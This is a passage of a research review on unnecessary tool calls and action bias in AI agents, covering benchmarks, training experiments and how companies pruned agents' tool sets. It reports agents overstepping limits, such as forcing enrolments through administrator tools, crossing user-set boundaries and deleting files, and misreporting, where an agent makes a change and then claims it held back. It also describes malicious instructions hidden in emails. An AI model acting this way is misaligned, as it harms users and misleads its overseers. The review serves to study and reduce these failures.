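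There is better evidence that the efficiency reward didn't reduce accuracy. Metis scored 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points higher on all five benchmarks than the same starting model given outcome-only training on the same data. But raising the reward's weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered all five scores. On V\* Bench, a test of visual perception, the score fell from 91.1% to 87.4%, below the 88.7% from outcome-only training. Yan and colleagues think the model had begun to skip tool calls it needed, but they don't report how often it called tools at each weight.

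### What the training examples contain

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on example transcripts, which it learns to imitate. If nearly every transcript includes a tool call, the model gets few examples of answering without an available tool, and it may learn to use a tool whenever one is available.

In 2025, Qian and colleagues tried to reduce overuse with better training examples, using a dataset of about 5,000 questions. The questions covered math, facts that change over time, and requests that leave out something the user wants. Each question combined parts that models handle well with parts they don't. GPT-4o divided the questions into steps, marked which steps needed a tool, and wrote a justification for each decision. The available tools ran code, searched the web or asked the user a question.

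Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models made an average of 24% fewer tool calls than the original models, which had the same tools and could choose when to use them. On GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.53 calls per problem to 0.76 with almost the same accuracy. Four of the five models made more calls on the incomplete requests, but those requests required them to ask the user for missing details.

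The training was less successful at getting models to answer without any tool. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate on GSM8K fell from 66.2% to 37.8%. On harder math problems, its calls per problem more than halved, but its overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. That rate counts every problem with at least one needless call, so the model had mostly stopped making repeated calls within a problem.

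The training data could explain this. Qian and colleagues kept only questions with some steps that needed tools and some that didn't. Every training question therefore included at least one tool call, even though 55% to 87% of the steps, depending on the subject, had none. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether adding questions solved entirely without tools would have helped.

Yan and colleagues more directly blame older training examples, many of which came from weaker models that used tools for questions newer models can answer unaided. For Metis, they removed examples that the starting model solved in all eight attempts without tools. They also had another model reject examples with pointless tool calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear, and added examples of reasoning without tools.

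No version of Metis was trained on the unfiltered examples, so the results can't show how much the filtering helped. The filtering probably wasn't enough to prevent overuse. The outcome-only model in the direct comparison used the same training data as Metis, and if the 98% rate comes from that model, it called tools almost every time even after learning from the filtered examples.

A controlled test of the fine-tuning explanation would fine-tune the same model on two equally large sets of examples. Both would make tools available, but only one would include questions answered without a tool call. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues ran this comparison, so the explanation is plausible but has much less support than the one based on rewards.

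### From small open models to deployed agents

All the reward experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, on math, search or questions about images. Zeng and colleagues caution that their results, which come only from Python and math, may not apply to other tools. The leading laboratories publish little about how they reward tool use, so it is unclear whether their models' needless calls have the same cause. For example, GPT-5.2 rarely called Python on easy GSM8K problems, which could be due to a call penalty, different training examples or greater confidence in its own arithmetic.

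The penalties would also need to change for agents that do more than answer questions. The rewards in these experiments count every call equally, whether it reads a file or sends a payment. They also don't increase for a check that leaves the final result unchanged, so an agent that checked a charge before refunding it would receive a lower reward than one that guessed right.

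## Acting when no action is right

Some unnecessary tool calls change things outside the conversation, for example by cancelling a booking, deleting a file or editing code that already works. Tests of such actions mostly find that agents act too readily, though some also find agents doing nothing when they should act. Hardly any of the tests show that having a particular tool caused the action.

### What counts as action bias

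Action bias is a tendency to act where doing nothing would be at least as good. The term comes from research on human decisions. A standard example is football goalkeepers, who nearly always dive to one side for a penalty kick, although they would save more shots by staying in the middle.

Suppose a user sends an agent a bug report. If the agent reads the same file four times, that is overuse, which wastes time but doesn't change the code. If someone has already fixed the bug and the agent edits the code anyway, that looks like action bias. If the agent deletes the project's tests because the user told it to, it is obeying a bad instruction. If it fixes the bug and then rewrites an unrelated function, it was right to act but exceeded the request.

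Researchers need to test an agent on cases where it should act as well as cases where it shouldn't, to distinguish a bias toward acting from poor judgement. An agent that edits working code 40% of the time and leaves broken code alone 40% of the time has poor judgement, but it isn't biased toward acting or not acting.

Language models don't lean towards action in every setting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' advice on moral dilemmas with people's. The models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. Another version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compares models with and without fine-tuning and concludes that fine-tuning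 probably causes both biases. These models only gave advice, so the result doesn't predict what an agent will do with a payment tool. But it does mean we can't assume that language models in general have a built-in bias to act.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task changes one detail of the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy document, and asks the agent to confirm in a registry that 2024 is the approved version. In the task where the agent should hold back, the registry lists 2025 as the approved version.

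The tasks run in 42 simulated environments with a total of 541 tools. In 131 pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, for example by sending an email. To pass the half of the pair where it should not act, the agent must not make the change and must also openly refuse or ask for clarification. In the other 132 pairs, the user only wants a report or an analysis, so the result depends entirely on how a judge model, GPT-5.4, classifies the reply. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 4 of 200 replies.

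The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which an agent gets both halves right. An agent that always acts gets one half of every pair right and the other half wrong, so it scores zero. So does an agent that always refuses. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability *a* gets both halves right with probability

$$a(1-a) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

It therefore can't be expected to score above 25%, and only an agent that can tell the two halves apart will do much better.

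Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on every task. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
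| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are effectively tied. Among the pairs that both completed, Gemini alone passed 35 and Opus alone passed 36. Gemini usually does the task when it should, but it fails about a third of the cases where it should hold back. Opus holds back more reliably but fails almost a quarter of the tasks it should do.

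Scores above 59.5% are possible. Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% in a different harness, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% to 62.9% when given a strict instruction to check each request before acting. The same instruction lowered Opus from 59.1% to 51.2%, because the model then declined 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%.

### How much of the gap is action

The average model did 21 percentage points better when it should act than when it should hold back. Much of this gap comes from the scoring rather than from a bias toward action. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it didn't make the change but also didn't say that it was refusing. Liu and colleagues reasonably count these runs as failures because silence leaves the user uninformed, but the agent didn't act in them. If they counted as restraint, the average for holding back would rise to about 77%, close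 to the 81% for acting. Many of the remaining failures are reports that the agent should have qualified or withheld, and these changed nothing either.

Liu and colleagues also measured the lean directly. Let *H* be the share of tasks an agent declined when it should have, and *F* the share it declined when it should have acted. The measure is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. If an agent wrongly declines as often as it wrongly goes ahead, *c* is zero. A positive *c* means that it goes ahead too often. Gemini 3 Flash declined only 5.4% of the tasks it should have done but also missed more than half of those it should have declined, which gives it a *c* of 0.85, the highest of the 17. Every model had a positive value, although those of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.01) and GPT-5 (0.04) were indistinguishable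 from zero.

This is better evidence of a lean toward acting, because a model that merely fails at hard tasks doesn't get a higher *c*. But it relies on the judge's reading of the reply, so a model that does nothing without saying so still counts as going ahead. The models clearly decline too rarely, but this doesn't show how often they make harmful changes. They also weren't more careful when the user wanted a change. The judge classified 63% of replies as refusals in those cases, and 62% when the user wanted only a report.

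### The reasons agents miss

The pairs cover eight reasons to hold back. The last column averages the published scores of the 17 models.

| Reason to hold back | Example | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the task | A relief order requires a stock check, and the agent has no tool for it | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | A cancellation depends on an identity check that returns errors | 56% |
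| The agent discovers a danger | The file it is analysing turns out to be under embargo | 55% |
| The request lacks a detail | The user doesn't say which flight | 51% |
| The request has several meanings | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| The stakes are high | The user asks for the deletion of every file in a folder | 36% |
| The requirements conflict | The user wants the same cabin class and a different one | 33% |
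| The evidence conflicts | A file gives one approval year and the registry another | 28% |

Agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool and worst when they had to notice a contradiction. When a task came in two versions, one with consistent requirements and one with conflicting requirements, agents completed the consistent version correctly about 90% of the time but recognized that the conflicting version was impossible only 41% of the time.

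The pairs with missing tools come closest to testing whether having a tool makes an agent act, because their two halves differ only in the tools. In most of the other pairs, both halves offer the same tools. But even the missing-tool pairs can't answer the question. Removing the tool also changes the right response from acting to refusing, so the comparison measures whether the agent notices what is missing. And if the missing tool is the one that makes the change, the agent can't make the change even if it is inclined to.

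The high-stakes pairs partly measure obedience. When a user told Gemini 3 Flash to archive one file and then delete everything in the documents folder, it did so without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made. At a user's request, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro ordered a transfer of $5,000,000 from a personal account, which failed only because the account held $4,825.33. Asking for confirmation would have been safer in both cases, but the user had requested exactly these actions.

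Some reasons not to act become apparent only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already returned the decisive information and the agent carried on. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly see the problem and fail to comply. But a tool returning information doesn't prove that the agent used it, just as finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't prove that the model used it. Some individual runs give clearer evidence. GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced the analysis anyway. GPT-5.5 called a required identity check five times, got an error each time, and still cancelled the booking.

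### Cancelling the flight first

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent can search for seats repeatedly without affecting the booking, but cancelling gives up the current seat, which the user may not get back. It is therefore safe to cancel only after the agent has found a suitable seat and confirmed that it can book it.

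Liu and colleagues observed leading models cancelling a user's flight before looking for a replacement. The agent then finds no suitable seat and accurately reports that the rebooking has failed, but the user now has no flight. In one test item, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking requirements contradicted each other, a contradiction they could have seen from the request alone.

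The agent made too few look-ups, like an agent that issues a refund before checking the charge, so a count of unnecessary calls would not include this mistake.

Liu and colleagues call it post-hoc abstention when an agent makes a change and then claims to have held back. It occurred in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in about one in ten of the tasks where the user wanted a change. This is worse than making the change openly because the user may believe nothing has happened.

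### A stronger tool than the task needs

Sometimes an agent is right to act but uses more power than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three stronger ones, which might have administrator access, bypass checks or affect more records. Two judge models and human reviewers checked that any of the six can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a stronger tool.

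In one scenario, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned a temporary error and a message to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through despite the usual constraints. Retrying would have worked, because every ordinary tool fails on its first call and succeeds on its second.

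Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns while an ordinary one remained untried. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a stronger tool. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Fewer runs were still open at each stage, so the probability of switching rose from about 1% to at least 2.4% and then at least 6.7%.

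Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, later reran the scenarios on eight models and included a condition without errors. In that condition, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With errors, their over-privileged rates were 56.6% and 63.4%. These two models therefore had little preference for powerful tools until they encountered errors.

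The rerun also shows how much the original measure leaves out. That measure doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then uses a stronger one, even though a retry would have succeeded.

| Model | Stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones | Stronger tool at any point | Task completed | Task completed without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
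| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool in 87.3% of scenarios, although its rate in the first column is fairly low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rates partly because it gives up. It typically tries each ordinary tool once, gets three errors, and reports that it couldn't do the task, often adding that it chose not to use the stronger tools. Retrying the ordinary tools would have been just as safe as stopping and would have completed the task.

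Exact rates depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's over-privileged rate was 55.9% originally but 12.9% in the rerun. When Parkinson and colleagues added an irrelevant detail, a typical response time, to each tool's description, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, mainly because it called a tool in more cases.

Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced early use of the stronger tools, but most models tended to use them later instead. Adding an instruction to use the least power necessary and to retry ordinary tools worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%.

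Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to avoid over-privileged tools. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one such method, its refusal rate on a test of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its over-privileged rate also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so a model that has learned only to spot harmful requests has not learned to avoid using an over-privileged tool for it.

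ToolPrivBench gives direct evidence that agents choose a stronger tool when a weaker one that is also available would be enough. It doesn't show that giving agents more powerful tools leads to more unneeded actions overall, because every run offers all six tools. Neither experiment tests whether an agent without the stronger tools would retry, give up or do something else. The payment experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B removed the tool, but its text-only models could not make a transfer.

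### Editing code that already works

Coding agents often receive bug reports that are out of date. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested whether agents leave working code alone by giving them 200 real bug reports for which the correct fix had already been applied. The agents could add tests or documentation, but any change to the program itself counted as an error. The five models made such changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

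The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the program unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

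Under the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone almost equally often, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. But it left the code alone far more often when the instruction presented that as acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues infer that agents need to know that doing nothing can count as success. They suspect reinforcement learning causes the unnecessary edits, because most of its coding tasks require a change.

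With the bug report alone, however, most of Sonnet's unneeded edits came from runs in which it never recognized that the bug was gone. Sonnet recognized this in 90.8% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 25.7% of those where it made unneeded edits. Misjudgement therefore seems to explain more of these edits than a tendency to act against its own conclusion. These percentages are approximate because a judge model determined from the record of each run whether Sonnet had recognized that the bug was gone, and it made a fair number of mistakes.

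Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits to action bias, but another of their experiments fits that explanation poorly. They gave agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both models were less likely to edit the broken code than the working code. Averaged over working and broken code, Sonnet made the right choice about 47% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini about 42%, slightly worse than chance.

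These bugs were harder than average, since they had defeated the weaker model. Even so, an agent with a general bias to act wouldn't ignore so much broken code. A more likely explanation is that the agents could see that someone had attempted a fix but couldn't tell whether it worked. The instruction to change nothing if the bug was gone raised the rates of wrong inaction to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Every agent in this study could edit the code, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having an editing tool. A useful comparison would be to give agents with read-only access the same tasks and ask them whether the code needs a change. If their answers were right more often than the actions of agents with editing tools, the ability to edit would be part of the cause of unnecessary edits.

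Agents also add unneeded code when a bug does need fixing. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 7,660 successful runs and finds that about 11% of the units of code in an agent's patch were unnecessary. Human developers do this too. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers who originally fixed the bugs, while three Gemini Flash models left more. A test that counts every unneeded line as a fault therefore holds agents to a standard that human developers don't meet.

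### Going beyond the request

An agent that exceeds its request is right to act but does too much. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked for a tidy-up without listing which files were off limits. Of the four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands), three destroyed a file called ".env.old". Files like this often hold old passwords and settings, which the user may still need. The agents could have completed the request without touching the file.

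Even recent models often act without authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The harness, the software that runs the model, also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.5% in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Both models completed about 95% of their tasks, so a test that checked only completion would have revealed few problems. These comparisons between models and between harnesses don't isolate the effect of any one tool.

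Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as unnecessary. *OverAct* (2026) counts any access beyond what the user's literal words require. If someone asks a banking agent to check a balance, opening recent transactions would exceed the request by that standard, although some users would be glad to hear about a suspicious payment. *OverAct* therefore distinguishes the access its test allows from the access a particular user would prefer, and doesn't claim that all excess access is unwelcome.

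An action is more clearly excessive when the agent could have finished without it. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each offer a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that the user hasn't authorized. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut wasn't needed to complete them.

*ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents 30 security exercises in which the target lies beyond a boundary the user has told them not to cross, so an agent that respects the boundary must fail the exercise. Agents crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, and models of very similar ability differed substantially. Each exercise also has a version without the boundary, which measures whether the agent can reach the target. The two versions have different rules but the same tools, so they show how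 agents treat an explicit limit when they already have the means to break it.

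## Choosing which tools an agent sees

An agent without a refund tool can't issue an unneeded refund, however badly it judges the request. No instruction or training method gives that certainty, which is the best reason to remove a tool. It is less clear whether having fewer tools also improves how an agent uses the ones it keeps. Most studies of this question measure whether the agent picks the right tool, not whether it needed to call one.

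### Unneeded calls as the set grows

*OverAct* comes closest to measuring how the number of available tools affects unnecessary calls. Its agents can look up private data in eight domains, such as banking and healthcare. The score is the number of tools an agent called divided by the smallest number that would satisfy the user's literal request. With six tools, seven models averaged 1.72, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. When asked for an update on a user's finances, one agent fetched the checking balance, which the benchmark counted as sufficient, and then the savings balance, transactions, cards and account details.

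The researchers then kept the requests the same and varied the number of tools from 4 to 48. The ratio rose to 1.97 with 24 tools and then levelled off, at 2.00 with 36. Each domain has six tools of its own, so most of the added tools were unrelated to the request.

Models seem to make more calls when the tools are related to the request. In a second test, with Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, every tool belonged to the request's domain. The ratio rose from 3.60 with ten tools to 4.21 with fifteen, and didn't change significantly at twenty. These ratios aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test used longer tool definitions and left out precisely worded requests. Wording also has a large effect. With six tools, models made almost no extra calls on precise requests but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary on vague ones.

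A developer who wants fewer unneeded calls should first remove the tools most similar to the ones a task needs, since unrelated tools do less harm. The remaining set also has to match the task's needs almost exactly, because when a prompt's list of permitted tools included extras, models used the extras roughly in proportion to their number.

### Picking the wrong tool

More studies measure whether agents choose the right tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because near-duplicates crowded out the right tool.

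Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to decide how many tools to show a model for each query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the program chose the number, compared with 87.1% when the model always saw five tools. Every query had a correct tool, so the experiment did not test whether the model would call a tool when it should call none.

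A shorter list of tools helps some models choose among them, but not others. *InData* (2025) gave models questions about data along with either 100 tools or only the tools used in a verified solution. Small models did better with the short list, but large models did better with all 100, perhaps because the extra tools gave them other ways to reach the answer.

*ToolMATH* (2026) could help separate the two kinds of error. It adds up to 100 distracting tools to math problems, keeping the tools the problem needs in one condition and removing them in another. When the needed tools are removed, any call is either a workaround or a mistake.

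### What companies measured when they cut their sets

Three companies have published results from changing their own agents' tools. GitHub cut the default set in its coding assistant, Copilot, and put the remaining tools into groups that the model can open. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that loads other tools' definitions on demand. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes an internal agent that answers questions about company data. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes replacing specialised tools with general ones.

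| Company | Change | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 40 default tools cut to 13 | Benchmarks with the full set, and an online A/B test of speed | Success up 2 to 5 percentage points; responses 400 milliseconds faster |
| Anthropic | Definitions loaded by search | The same internal tests without search | Opus 4 from 49% to 74%; Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1% |
| Vercel | 17 tools replaced by a command line and a database query tool | The old agent on the same five queries | Success from 4 of 5 to 5 of 5; average time from 275 to 77 seconds |
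| GitHub | Specialised code-reading tools replaced by general ones, with new instructions | A control group in production | Reviews about 20% cheaper, at similar quality |

All four reports include a comparison, but none counts unnecessary calls. GitHub says Copilot called unnecessary tools when it had the full set, but doesn't say how often. It also attributes the same gain of 2 to 5 points to the smaller set in one place and to the smaller set plus a new routing system in another, so the effect of set size alone is uncertain.

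In Anthropic's results, the problem persisted in the better model, as search eliminated 42% of Opus 4.5's errors, compared with 49% of Opus 4's. The gain was smaller for Opus 4.5, at 8.6 points compared with 25, mainly because it made fewer errors without search.

Vercel's evidence is the weakest. One extra success in five queries could easily be luck, and the company changed the prompt and the agent's access to files along with the tools. The reported step counts are also inconsistent. The old agent averaged about 12 steps per query, but its worst run took 100, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20.

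### Loading tools on demand

In Anthropic's version, the developer supplies every definition but marks most as deferred. At first, the model sees the search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and perhaps three to five tools it uses often. To work with GitHub, it searches for "github", and the harness adds the few matching definitions to the context. Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools uses about 8,700 tokens before any work begins, compared with 77,000 when every definition loads at the start.

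Deferring a tool adds a step before the agent's first call to it. Anthropic considers the method less useful when an agent has fewer than ten tools or uses most of them in every session. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes how Copilot has since begun loading tool definitions by search too, but still advises users to turn off tools they don't need.

Search can also fail to find the right tool. When Repantis and colleagues ranked 370 tools by keywords and showed about seven per query, the right tool was on the list 90.3% of the time. Showing 50 raised this only to 90.8%. Ranking by meaning helped much more, putting the right tool among the first five 97.5% of the time. GitHub's routing by meaning made the needed tool visible in advance in 94.5% of benchmark cases, compared with 69.0% for its fixed default list.

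Loading tools on demand saves context and keeps irrelevant definitions out of view. It doesn't limit what the agent can do, because the model can call any tool it finds, so it doesn't protect against a model that searches for a delete function and uses it.

### Few tools and little power are different goals

Vercel cut its agent's tools from 17 to 2, but one of the two can run any command. Vercel could allow this because commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with copies of the files. GitHub's 13 core tools also include a terminal. Both companies gave their agents fewer tools to choose from but left them able to do almost anything the environment permits.

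A developer who wants to limit an agent's power has to replace general tools with narrow ones. A function that returns one customer's order can't read the payroll, but a database query tool can, unless the database's permissions block it. Removing a narrow tool achieves little while a general one remains, since an agent with a command line can delete a file without a delete function.

Narrow tools take more work to maintain, and they can limit a capable model. Vercel wrote that it had spent more time maintaining its specialised tools and checks than improving the agent, and that it had to readjust them with every model update. It also warned that direct file access worked only because its files were well documented.

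GitHub's experience with its code-review agent shows that general tools aren't automatically better. The agent's old tools returned extra surrounding code with each result, which had suited earlier models. When GitHub replaced them with the simple search and read tools from its command-line assistant, the agent explored the repository without focus, cost more and found fewer problems. GitHub fixed this by rewriting the instructions so that the agent started from the proposed change, searched narrowly and read only the relevant lines. The agent made about as many tool calls as before, but more of them were relevant. Similar instructions brought no such gain in the command-line assistant, whose tasks often require exploration.

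### Descriptions, instructions and model versions

Better descriptions mostly help an agent choose between tools and fill in their parameters. Anthropic reports that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. But agents are also more likely to call a tool when its parameters fit the request or its description is fuller, so a developer who improves a tool's definition should check whether the agent starts calling it when it shouldn't.

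Instructions can reduce unneeded calls, but they usually prevent some needed ones too. Sun and colleagues found this with prompts that discouraged tool use, and Paturi and colleagues found it with the instruction that tools are optional. In *OverAct*, telling DeepSeek-v4-Pro to access only the minimum data cut its ratio from 2.39 to 1.32, but also cut the share of necessary tools it called from 96% to 85%.

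The form of the instruction matters. On less precise requests, asking four models to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, apparently because the models treated a stated reason as permission. Asking them to remove calls they couldn't justify lowered the ratio to 1.74, while needed calls fell only from 94% to 91%.

More guidance doesn't always help. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, five of the eight models did best with both a least-privilege instruction and privilege labels, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the instruction alone. The instruction raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed without a stronger tool from 50.9% to 68.9%, and adding the labels lowered it to 65.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 11.9% to 30.0% with the instruction alone, but only to 20.0% with both.

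Developer guidance therefore depends on the model version. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has a section on controlling "agentic eagerness", and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI advises developers of coding agents to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* links to a separate prompting guide for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic covers "tool use triggering" in its guidance for Claude Opus 4.8, and its *Prompting best practices* now begins with how individual models differ.

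Instructions written for an older model can also become unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on coding tests. An instruction that reduced one model's searching may have no effect on its successor, or may prevent searches the successor needs, so developers should retest it whenever they change models.

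### Showing dangerous tools only when authorised

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes changing which tools an agent sees at every step. It builds on a filter from *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) that shows only the tools that advance the task from its current state, and adds a check for authorisation. Each tool has a written contract that lists its requirements, its outputs, its risk and any authorisation needed beforehand.

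The harness looks for the sequence of calls to the goal with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{number of calls} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}$$

A harmless tool has a risk of 0, one that makes a reversible change has a risk of 1, and one that takes an irreversible or outside action has a risk of 4. A route's score is its number of calls plus λ times its total risk, and the route with the lowest score is preferred. If an agent can reach the goal with one high-risk call or four harmless ones, the harmless route scores 4 whatever the value of λ. With λ = 0.5, the high-risk route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and is preferred. With λ = 2, it scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the harmless route is preferred.

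The harness then shows the agent the first tool in the chosen sequence, unless that tool is risky and has not been authorised. In that case, it shows a tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If no such tool exists, the harness stops and asks for help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 synthetic tasks with about 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that followed any malicious instruction hidden in an email or file, as long as the tool named in the instruction was visible to the agent.

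| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Malicious calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.0 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.7 | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.5 | 75% |
| Those for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those for the next step, if authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The zero follows from the design, since the agent can't call tools the harness withholds, but it is still a guarantee as long as the harness enforces it and the contracts are right. The program completed every task under all five methods, so these results can't show whether hiding tools helps or hinders ordinary work. When λ was badly set, at 0.5, the harness favored forbidden shortcuts and got stuck, and half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed.

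Seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, had the same results of 25% and 0% for the last two methods. Every model called the dangerous tool every time it was visible, probably because the models had little else to call. The harness forced a tool call at each step wherever the service allowed it, and the filter showed only tools for the next step. Iyer and Babu didn't test these models with all the tools visible, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding tools changes a real model's behaviour.

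The guarantee also depends on where the authorisation comes from. If the text of an email can set "recipient confirmed" to true, an attacker can open the gate. In the benchmark, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. A real deployment would need a stricter rule, because a user who asks for a summary of an email hasn't approved deleting it. Once the gate is open, nothing stops the agent from using the tool on the wrong record.

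### Limits and approval

A harness can also leave the tools visible and restrict the calls. Stopping an agent after repeated useless searches worked better than asking it to stop, but a fixed cap also cuts off useful calls, as it did in *BizAgentBench*. A more selective harness would reject exact repeats of a look-up when nothing has changed since the last one, so the agent would lose no information.

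For powerful tools, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a preview, a confirmation and a way to undo the action. No measured effect supports this recommendation, but it makes sense for rare actions with serious consequences. Approval takes time and attention, so if a harness requests it for every file read, people will probably learn to click "yes" automatically. The request also has to include the relevant facts, because a person who sees only "Cancel booking?" won't know that the identity check failed five times.

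### The case against a narrow set

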